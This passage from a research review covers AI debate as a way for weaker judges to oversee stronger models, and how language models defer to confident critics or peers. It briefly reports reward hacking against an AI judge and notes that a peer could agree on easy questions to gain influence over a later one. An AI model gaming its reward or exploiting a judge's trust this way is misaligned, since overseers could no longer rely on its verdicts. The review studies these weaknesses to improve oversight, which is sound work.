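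People who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Those who began with the true belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's result is statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found the opposite pattern for claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Accuracy rose by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs, but by 4.7% among sceptics. Debate may correct a mistaken guess about an unfamiliar technology more easily than a strongly held belief. The Buenos Aires researchers chose unfamiliar topics partly to test weaker beliefs.

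People's confidence after reading a debate was a useful sign of whether they were right. Judgements made with confidence of at least 75 were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were correct 94% of the time. Discussion among the judges weakened this link. When people in the Buenos Aires study discussed the debate in small groups, their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

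The researchers also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models acting as judges, and found no general gain. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
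| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. The other two small open models also became less accurate. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, but Khan and colleagues' model judges started near chance because they didn't have the story. Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge new information, which may also explain why people gained more than models in the Buenos Aires study.

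To create more room for change, the Buenos Aires researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, which brought average starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 7.1 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were small and not significant. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a general statement about weaker models.

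In consultancy, a lone adviser swayed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, in both directions. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. The researchers interpret this as deference to the single advocate. After a debate, its accuracy changed little, from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. With an opponent present, the judge kept its correct beliefs but also its mistakes. Some of this resistance to change may come from the prompt, which told the model to argue from its assigned belief and also to revise it for good reasons.

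Adding more judges didn't reliably help. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven-judge panels that combined different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

### Checking a critic or taking its word

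Even when the judge can see everything it needs, it may not examine what an opponent says. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems, logic puzzles and mathematics. One model proposed a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same company then judged whether the solution was correct. This setup is less adversarial than the debates above because the critic never has to defend a position it considers false.

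They scored judges with macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, giving both equal weight. A perfect judge scores 1. The June 2026 version of their post has results for eight combinations of task and models:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
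| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

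Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. A commenter objected that macro-F1 penalises judges that favour one verdict, and a lone consultant makes judges more likely to accept a solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50% on this measure, whichever verdict it favours. Balanced accuracy was 5.8 to 14.3 points higher with debate in the same five combinations, so the gain isn't just a change in how readily judges accept solutions.

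Debate looks less favourable when compared with a judge that saw only the solution. On mathematics, gpt-oss scored 0.750 without any argument, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, so debate avoided the harm caused by consultancy but did not improve on the solution alone. Qwen3-4B scored lower after a mathematics debate than with the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts of their less capable models and found that consultants who defended their solutions at length produced much more false agreement than the other formats did.

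According to the researchers, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check the criticism. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can trace the program on that input. A judge that merely repeats that the critic found an error has accepted the criticism on authority.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a May preprint covering only code and logic, scored a set of written verdicts for whether the judges did their own checking. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. In the other two, they checked less when a critic was present. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

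Those rates don't prove that the successful judges reached their verdicts independently. In the pairs that gained, the judges' scores were within three points of their critics', which would also happen if the judges copied the critics. The June post gives some reason to suspect copying. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases a judge identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Yet this judge had appeared to do its own checking in 98% of the code debate verdicts reviewed. Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite being told to verify the solution themselves.

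Part of that drop may come from question difficulty, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would also make more mistakes alone. A cleaner test would show the judge the same solution with a correct criticism in one run and an equally firm but mistaken one in another. Without that test, it is unclear how much these judges deferred.

Deferring to the critic can still raise accuracy if the critic is better than the judge. If the two are equally good, as they were for gpt-oss on code, deferring makes little difference on average. But a judge that relies on the critic's word has no protection against a critic that is confidently wrong or has a reason to mislead. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no such reason, so their results can't show how the judges would handle a dishonest critic.

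Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals barely changed the verdicts. Longer exchanges may matter more when the judge is very weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained with rewards from an AI judge. The researchers weakened one judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Its verdicts held up better during training when it read a critique, and better still when the first debater could reply. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply did not help further.

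### Why debaters' confidence is a poor guide

If a judge who can't check the arguments asks each debater how sure it is, both are likely to give high figures, as Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average about 50.

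The researchers repeated the exercise with each model debating a copy of itself. In one version, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, both sides could see each other's estimates. The last column shows how often both sides ended up more than 75% sure of winning:

| Debate | Average at opening | Average at closing | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
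| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The models became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments, even though the debates were zero-sum. Bluffing doesn't easily explain this, because their private estimates were as high as their public ones. Telling the models that they had a 50% chance of winning brought their average opening confidence to exactly 50%, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Individual models' averages ranged from 36% to 57%.

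People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. But the students' estimates varied far more than the models', so a student's high estimate could at least stand out from the rest.

These were estimates of the chance of winning debates on questions with no agreed right answer, and the judges never saw them. They don't show whether a debater is more confident when it defends the truth, or whether the speeches sounded more certain. They do suggest that asking adversarial debaters for their confidence would often produce two similarly high figures.

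A debater's sincerity may affect how well it argues, but a sincere debater can still be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each model for its view five times and again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which all four models answered consistently. The models then debated for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

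The debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that contradicted the model's beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge that rewards clear writing could therefore favour the less sincere case. Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, and they tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

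Carro and colleagues see the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But they point out that a debater that sincerely believes a falsehood could argue as effectively as its opponent. Another possible explanation for the result is that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have shared many of the debaters' moral views and so found those positions more convincing from the start. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the judge's own view on each question and compare cases where it agreed with the debater to cases where it didn't.

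## Do debating models give up correct answers to confident peers?

Language models often give up a correct answer when a peer contradicts it. Firm wording makes this considerably more likely in the one model for which an experiment isolates the effect. But whether a model switches depends more on which model is being contradicted than on which model is contradicting it, and a model is often much less likely to switch when it can see its own earlier answer.

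### The same wrong answer, firm or hedged

The cleanest estimate comes from *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), an October preprint. Ni took 300 four-option questions from MMLU-Pro that the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Without advice, the model got 0.9% of them wrong. Ni then added a note favouring the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. The firm version read "The answer is B", and the hedged version read "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure."

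The note came from another participant, the session organiser or a named professor. It appeared in the system message (the developer's instructions at the top of a prompt), just before the question or after the answer options. Some notes contained only the claim, and others added a persuasive false argument. Averaged over speakers and positions, firm wording raised the error rate by 16 points for notes with only the claim and by 27 points for notes with an argument.

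These are the error rates for notes from the organiser and the participant. The professor's were close to the organiser's.

| Note and position | Organiser, firm | Organiser, hedged | Participant, firm | Participant, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note, system message | 19.9% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Bare note, before question | 29.3% | 9.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Bare note, after options | 49.9% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 6.6% |
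| With argument, system message | 89.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% | 39.9% |
| With argument, before question | 90.0% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| With argument, after options | 81.9% | 32.0% | 26.8% | 21.0% |

Error rates with a note ranged from 5.0%, for a hedged claim by a participant in the system message, to 90.0%, for a firm claim by the organiser that came with an argument and preceded the question.

The participant is the closest match to a debating peer, and confident wording from the participant had about half the headline effect. Averaged over the three positions, firm wording added 8 points to the effect of the participant's bare note and 15 to that of the note with an argument. When the note came after the question, as a peer's message usually does in a debate, firm wording added 11 points for the bare note and only 6 for the note with an argument.

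The claim's position also had a large effect. Moving a bare claim from after the options to before the question lowered the error rate by 7.8 points, but the same move raised it by 27.3 points when the claim came with an argument. Two experiments on confident peers could therefore get quite different results just by putting the peer's message in different places.

This is good evidence that firm wording can make a model give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right. The model answered these questions reliably on its own, so neither version of the note should have changed its answers. But the firm and hedged notes in this comparison always named a wrong option, so we can't tell whether firm wording would also have made correct advice more effective. The hedged sentence was also longer than the firm one, and the main comparison used only one phrase for each level of confidence.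 A second set of phrases, tested only on bare notes, changed the error rate in the same direction but by less.

The main result also covers only one model, one language and one benchmark. Ni cites a comparison in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers and under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The 16- and 27-point figures may therefore be far too high for some other models.

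### What an earlier answer protects

In the experiment above, the model saw the question and the note together. In a debate, a model has usually already answered and can see its answer. Ni tested this situation on 100 questions that the same model had answered correctly in only three to five of seven screening runs. Another participant then named an option, with or without an argument for it. Before this advice, the prompt included no earlier answer, the model's own earlier reasoning and answer, or the same reasoning and answer attributed to another participant.

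| Shown before the advice | Right answers lost: bare wrong claim | Right answers lost: with false argument | Wrong answers corrected: bare right claim | Wrong answers corrected: with true argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Model's own reasoning and answer | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Same text, attributed to someone else | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |

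When the model had access to its correct reasoning, a bare contradiction had almost no effect, but a false argument still overturned a fifth of its correct answers. Ni found that changing who the reasoning was attributed to made no reliable difference to how often the model kept its correct answers.

The same text also made the model more likely to keep wrong answers. A bare correct claim fixed 80.2% of its wrong answers when none of that text was visible, but only 23.3% when its faulty reasoning was visible. Part of this drop occurred because the visible reasoning also made the model less likely to correct itself without advice. After adjusting for this, the drop was still about 40 percentage points.

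Models that can see their own earlier answers during a debate should therefore give up fewer correct answers to confident peers, but they will also correct fewer errors when the peers give no reasons. Ni didn't vary how firm the advice was in this second experiment, so we don't know how much firm wording sways a model that can see its earlier answer.

### A confident peer or a plausible answer?

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) reports that models conform most when they have little confidence in their own answer and perceive a peer as highly confident. The study defines perceived confidence in an unusual way, so the finding is less direct evidence of deference to confident peers than it appears.

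The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Cho and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each option before it saw a peer's answer, and defined its self-confidence as the probability of its first choice. They then told the model that "Agent A" had chosen an option, and defined perceived confidence as the probability the model had given that option. They varied perceived confidence by having the peer name the model's second choice, its least likely choice or a random one. Self-confidence varied naturally from question to question and was not manipulated.

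The model changed its answer on 48% of questions when the peer named its second choice, compared with 29% when the peer named its least likely choice. Four other OpenAI models also changed their answers more often when the peer named their second choice. The model was most likely to change its answer when it had low confidence in that answer and gave the peer's answer a relatively high probability.

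A model that gives every peer the same weight would also produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the peer's answer 0.30, so the odds of the peer's answer relative to its own are 0.5. If hearing from the peer triples those odds to 1.5, the model switches. If the peer's answer had a probability of only 0.02, the same tripling would raise the odds from 1/30 to 1/10, and the model would keep its own answer. The peer has the same influence in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the model gave the peer's answer a different probability at the start.

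*Herd Behavior* therefore shows that the model more readily accepts plausible alternatives, which is reasonable. It doesn't show that the model responds to how sure a peer sounds, because the peer always says it "thinks" its answer is right, so its expressed certainty never varies.

The study varied the peer's credentials, which mattered less. The model changed 51% of its answers when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had a high school diploma. Expertise in the question's subject had a larger effect on GPQA-Diamond, where the model changed 72% of its answers when the peer was an expert in the right field and 46% when the peer was an expert in another.

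Many of the changes did not lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the model changed 51% of its answers when a peer named the model's second choice, but its accuracy fell only from 45% to 41%. The model was already wrong more than half the time, and its second choice was sometimes right. Some of the changes may also have occurred if the question had been repeated without a peer, as in Hao and colleagues' decomposition of flips.

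In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) recorded the confidence that two reasoning models stated as they debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One model answered and estimated its confidence, and the other criticised the answer. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more messages. Both models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident.

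That relationship is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the confidence scores. A model that finds a clear error in its opponent's reasoning will probably report high confidence and also write a convincing criticism, which could persuade the opponent even without the score. Question difficulty may matter too, since both models started out less confident on the harder questions, where a mistake is probably also harder to demonstrate. Vamosi acknowledges that the data can't separate the effect of the score from that of a better argument.

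It's also unclear whether these changes were mistakes. When the models initially disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong answer in which the first speaker was more than 90% confident. The models were generally about as confident in wrong initial answers as in right ones, perhaps partly because the prompt told the first speaker to be confident.

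### The listener matters more than the speaker

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found no evidence in seven open-weight models that those with the most stable answers were the hardest to influence. We would expect that pattern if a model's certainty determined who persuades whom. The October preprint covers three tasks with two possible answers each: judging whether a text is positive or negative, answering common-sense questions and detecting sarcasm.

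Each model labelled every text ten times and explained its labels. Laustsen and colleagues then showed the model its own label and explanation next to those of a peer that disagreed, and asked for a new label. An influence score of 0 means the model didn't move towards the peer's label, and a score of 1 means it always switched. The table compares the four largest models from each family. "Stable" is the share of texts the model labelled the same way all ten times, and "influence" is its average score when the peer was a different model.

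| Listener | Sarcasm: stable | Sarcasm: influence | Common sense: stable | Common sense: influence | Sentiment: stable | Sentiment: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 97.9% | 0.86 | 97.4% | 0.78 | 98.6% | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 92.5% | 0.58 | 96.6% | 0.69 | 98.5% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.9% | 0.39 | 95.2% | 0.42 | 98.3% | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.9% | 0.14 | 64.2% | 0.42 | 83.7% | 0.65 |

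A model that gives stable answers on its own can still give way to peers. Gemma was almost perfectly consistent alone but gave way to nearly every peer, while gpt-oss-20b often changed its answers about sarcasm when alone but rarely did so when a peer disagreed. On sentiment, three models were equally stable but had very different influence scores. Across the four models and three tasks, more stable models tended to be more open to influence (a rank correlation of 0.61), but four models are too few to establish a general rule.

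Scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). Model size didn't reliably predict influence. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones at least as much as the large ones influenced them. Only the small Qwen model was clearly weak at persuading its larger counterpart.

These results are compatible with Ni's, because the two studies measured different things. Laustsen and colleagues measured how consistently a model answers when it is alone, and never told the peer how consistent it was. Ni changed the words a speaker used to express certainty and kept the listener the same. Neither study tested whether models with stable answers respond less to firm wording.

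A model can also give stable answers without knowing the correct ones. On the sarcasm task, Gemma always gave one particular label to 91.6% of the texts, although each of the two labels was correct for roughly half of all the texts, so it must have mislabelled more than a third of them. When a model defaults to one label with little evidence, it makes sense for it to take a peer's answer into account, and discussion improved performance most on this task. On the easier sentiment task, performance generally fell after discussion.

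These results are still in some tension with *Herd Behavior*, which found that models changed their answers more often when their self-confidence was low. That study compared different questions for the same model, while the table above compares different models. Within one model, a nearly undecided answer may be easier to overturn, even if models also differ in how much weight they give to peers. Laustsen and colleagues saw a clear link between initial and final probabilities only in gpt-oss-20b, but ten repeats give only a coarse estimate of those probabilities.

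Peers sometimes made the listener more committed to its original label instead. This happened in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment. Qwen 72B showed this effect most strongly, so it was less steady than its low influence scores suggest.

Some of Qwen 72B's resistance also came from seeing its earlier answer. When Llama 70B disagreed with it about sarcasm, the influence score was 0.13. The score rose to 0.76 when Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's earlier answer from the prompt, and to 0.53 when they kept both labels but removed both explanations. Llama 70B's score as a listener stayed at 0.53 when they removed its earlier answer, so the protection Ni measured in one model doesn't extend to all models.

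Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two sides' labels and explanations, so that each model saw its own view as the peer's and the peer's as its own. Llama 70B and gpt-oss-20b both tended to favour gpt-oss-20b's view, whether it was presented as their own or the peer's. On average, gpt-oss-20b's explanations were three times as long, so the experiment can't show whether the models preferred better reasons or longer explanations.

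### Trust built on past agreement

In these experiments, the model had no history with its peers. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) adds one with KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz contest. The model sees how several peers answered earlier questions before it reads their answers to a new one. The trust level is the share of earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model, from 0% to 100%.

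The benchmark adapts to each model. Song and colleagues first recorded its answer to every question and estimated its confidence from how widely its predictions spread over the options. In the new round, scripted peers either repeated the model's answer or opposed it. If the model was right, they opposed it with either the most or the least plausible wrong option. If it was wrong, they offered either another plausible wrong option or the correct answer. The results for Qwen2.5-14B show how trust changed the effect of the peers:

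| Model's first answer | Peers' answer | Outcome | Trust 0% | Trust 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | Right answer kept | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right | Most plausible wrong option | Right answer kept | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | Least plausible wrong option | Right answer kept | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | Correct answer | Error corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |

With no history of agreement, the model was better at rejecting an implausible answer than a plausible one. With a perfect history, it gave up the right answer about half the time, whether the wrong answer was plausible or not. Trust raised the rate of useful corrections by only 5 points, but lowered the rate at which the model kept its right answers under opposition by 13 to 22 points.

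If a model is usually right, a peer's past agreement with it can be evidence that the peer is reliable. But in KAIROS, the peers' behaviour in the new round doesn't depend on the trust level, so their history doesn't show whether they are right this time. The model had no way of knowing that. Trusting peers who have agreed with it may be reasonable elsewhere, but that trust is easy to exploit. A peer could agree on a series of easy questions to gain influence over a later one.

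The role of self-confidence is less clear. The untrained models' confidence averaged 0.88 when they kept a right answer and 0.58 when they corrected a wrong one. Less confident models may change their answers more readily, but the gap could also arise because right answers tend to have higher confidence to begin with. Confidence stayed about the same at every trust level, so a history of agreement changed the models' choices without lowering their confidence.

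Larger models kept somewhat more of their right answers. Qwen2.5 kept 67.2% at 3 billion parameters and 74.1% at 14 billion, and Llama kept 64.1% at 3 billion and 68.1% at 8 billion. This is compatible with the weak effect of size in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, where both the speaker and the listener were real models and their explanations varied in quality. KAIROS has no baseline in which the model answers again without peers, so small models may keep fewer right answers partly because their answers are less stable even without peers.

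Training improved the models' accuracy more than their resistance to peers. The best method Song and colleagues tried was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. After this training, the models averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers, still a drop of about 5 points.

### How a group loses a correct minority

Models that follow their peers more often can still do better as a group. In a second experiment from *Herd Behavior*, five copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed 500 difficult MMLU-Pro questions, and the group scored a point only if all five agreed on the right answer. Groups that saw reasons from highly educated peers, with disagreeing peers first, changed 63% of their answers and scored 29%. Groups that saw bare answers from less educated peers, with agreeing peers first, changed 36% and scored 16%. Seeing reasons may account for most of the difference.

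*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically when discussion corrects a group's error and when it entrenches one. The model depends mainly on two quantities. The single-agent accuracy, p, is the probability that an agent is right before discussion. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer instead of its own.

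In each round, an agent sees the answers of several others. If their majority agrees with its private belief, it states that belief. If not, it follows one of two paths:

- With probability c, it states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalisation rate.
- Otherwise, it states its own belief. It may then reconsider, and is more likely to do so the more of its peers disagree. The probability of reconsidering is ρ when all of them disagree, and reconsideration ends at the right answer with probability r.

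Consider a group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. Each correct agent faces a wrong majority. It is lost through silence with probability c × a, and through mistaken reconsideration with probability (1 − c) × ρ × (1 − r). But when it speaks up, it also prompts others to reconsider, and converts (1 − c) × ρ × r of them on average. If γ = ρ(2r − 1) is the net rate of correction, the correct minority grows only when:

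(1 − c) × γ > c × a

This gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5, ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, then γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by about 27% in the first rounds if agents withhold 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold 70% of the time. Above c*, the group can still finish with the right answer if enough agents start with it, but discussion no longer overturns a wrong majority. Discussion should therefore improve on a vote by less as c rises further above c*.

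Mansuri and colleagues tested this on conversation logs from nine language models. In the main task, each agent had private clues, and a group could find the right answer only by combining them. After each round, the researchers separately asked every agent for an answer that nobody else would see. They counted an agent as withholding when its private answer differed from the majority's but its next public answer matched the majority's. They also varied the instructions, telling agents to answer honestly, to value group cohesion, or neither.

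The gain from discussion fell as withholding rose above the critical rate, as the model predicts. Two other benchmarks, HiddenBench and MedEInst, showed the same pattern. On a third, MuSiQue, the relationship was unclear. Agents facing dissent on that benchmark were more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones, so the model predicts that discussion would not help, however little they withheld.

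The logs aren't enough to establish cause, because instructions that reduce withholding may also change how agents reason. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers set the withholding rate directly. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them always to state their own belief helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

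The term "withholding" also covers agents that have changed their minds. If an agent finds the majority convincing and switches both its public and private answers, the method counts this as withholding followed by internalisation. This matters most for reasoning models, which often adopted the majority's answer in private as well. Turning their reasoning off lowered the internalisation rate and increased the gain from discussion. Reasoning models also mostly shared clues that supported their own answer, which left the group without the evidence it needed.

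The model doesn't account for how confident each agent sounds. A confident majority could plausibly keep dissenters quiet, which would raise c, or make them adopt its answer more readily, which would raise a and so lower c*. Either change would make a wrong majority harder to overturn. Mansuri and colleagues didn't vary expressed confidence, so they didn't test for these effects.

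## How do confidence cues, spoken and unspoken, affect human groups?

People often follow whoever seems surest. This helps a pair when both partners want the same outcome and are about equally skilled, but when their skills differ widely, the pair can do worse than the better partner would alone.

The confidence heuristic, the habit of trusting the more confident speaker, works only if people with better evidence also sound surer. Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether confidence persuades listeners, not whether it comes from better evidence. Pulford and colleagues tested both by giving two partners evidence of different quality and paying them to agree on the right answer.

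In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the suspect, which the partner couldn't see. In the trials that tested the heuristic, one student's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. The partners talked for up to two minutes, then each wrote down a choice. They each earned 40p if they agreed on the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed.

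Two further experiments, with 41 and 39 pairs, used geometric shapes. Each student had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One partner's target clearly matched one of the two, while the other's was midway between them. In this table, confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100, and students rated it after the discussion:

| Task | Confidence with strong evidence | Confidence with weak evidence | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
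|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 69.7 | 57.2 | 60.9% | 31.9% |
| Shapes | 83.9 | 67.7 | 85.8% | 7.9% |
| Shapes, spoken or typed | 81.9 | 70.7 | 84.8% | 9.6% |

When chance agreement is subtracted, Pulford and colleagues' face task showed more persuasion than their shape task. They counted every agreement on the right answer as persuasion by the partner with strong evidence, and concluded that the effect was much larger with shapes. With only two shapes to choose from, partners often agree by chance. In pilot tests, people working alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53.0% with weak evidence. Two people choosing independently at those rates would both be right about 48% of the time, so discussion added roughly 38 percentage points. With nine faces, they would both be right only about 5% of the time, so discussion added about 56 points.

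The experiments varied the evidence rather than the confidence, so they can't show how much of the persuasion came from confidence alone. A student with a good likeness could also persuade a partner by pointing out that the ears or eyebrows matched. The shapes gave partners less to describe, and one typical conversation was "A?", "A" and "Yeah".

### Typing instead of talking

In their third experiment, Pulford and colleagues randomly assigned pairs to talk face to face or type messages from separate rooms. They expected the face-to-face pairs to do better because only those pairs could use facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. They found no significant difference in confidence or persuasion, though with 39 pairs they could have missed a small one. The result shows that the heuristic can work without nonverbal cues, but people may still use those cues when they have them.

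Students could still use timing as a cue in both formats. The partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials. Students who more often suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often, and this correlation was about as strong when their evidence was weak (0.43) as when it was strong (0.40). Speaking first without giving an answer, which often meant asking a question such as "So which one do you think?", showed no such correlation.

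A quick answer may therefore win agreement even when little evidence supports it. The experiment can't establish this, because it didn't assign the order in which partners answered. Students who were more dominant or less open were also more persuasive when evidence was weak, but neither trait made a detectable difference when evidence was strong.

### Talking and setting a confidence marker

Pairs can also share confidence as a rating. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, compared this with conversation in pairs of men who already knew each other. The partners saw two brief displays, each of six striped patches, and judged which display contained a patch with higher contrast. Each partner first decided privately. If they disagreed, one of them announced a joint decision, and both then learned whether it was right.

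In the form of communication the paper calls "nonverbal", the men used markers on a screen rather than body language. Each man moved his marker along a line, left for the first display or right for the second, up to five steps from the centre. A greater distance meant more confidence. When the partners disagreed, each could see where the other had put his marker. This deliberate rating is more like a stated number than a gesture or tone of voice.

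Bahrami and colleagues measured sensitivity by how sharply a person's answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. They then divided the pair's sensitivity by that of its better member, so a result above 1 means that the pair gained from working together. One experiment crossed conversation with the marker, using different pairs in each condition:

| What partners could share | Pairs | Did the pair beat its better member? |
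|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 14 | No |
| Decisions and marker | 15 | Not clearly (p = 0.064) |
| Decisions and talk | 15 | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Decisions, marker and talk | 15 | Yes (p = 0.026) |

Talk produced the clearest gain, and adding the confidence marker significantly reduced it. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that rating one's own confidence distracts from the conversation, but they did not test this. The data for talk alone and for decisions alone came from an earlier study, so the four groups may have differed in other ways.

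### When one partner is much less skilled

The results changed when one partner had much poorer information. In another experiment, Bahrami and colleagues added visual noise to the display of whichever partner had done worse in a preliminary test. Fifteen pairs talked and fifteen used only the marker.

The pairs that talked did significantly worse than their better member would have done alone, even though they received feedback throughout and one partner was clearly less accurate. The pairs that used the marker did about as well as their better member. Talking was therefore the better way to share confidence when partners were similarly accurate, but the marker was better when they weren't. Bahrami and colleagues suspect that conversation encourages people to treat each other as equally reliable, but their experiment doesn't identify which part of the conversation made the pairs do worse.

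They use a model called weighted confidence sharing to explain why unequal skill is a problem. In this model, a person's confidence is the strength of their impression divided by the usual amount of noise in their impressions. The pair adds the two partners' confidence, counting it as positive for one display and negative for the other, and picks the display that the total favours. After the division, both partners contribute the same amount of noise, but the less skilled partner contributes less signal. If the partners' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is:

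s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two partners with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If the second partner's sensitivity is 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92 and would do better to let the first partner decide alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker partner's sensitivity is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the better partner's.

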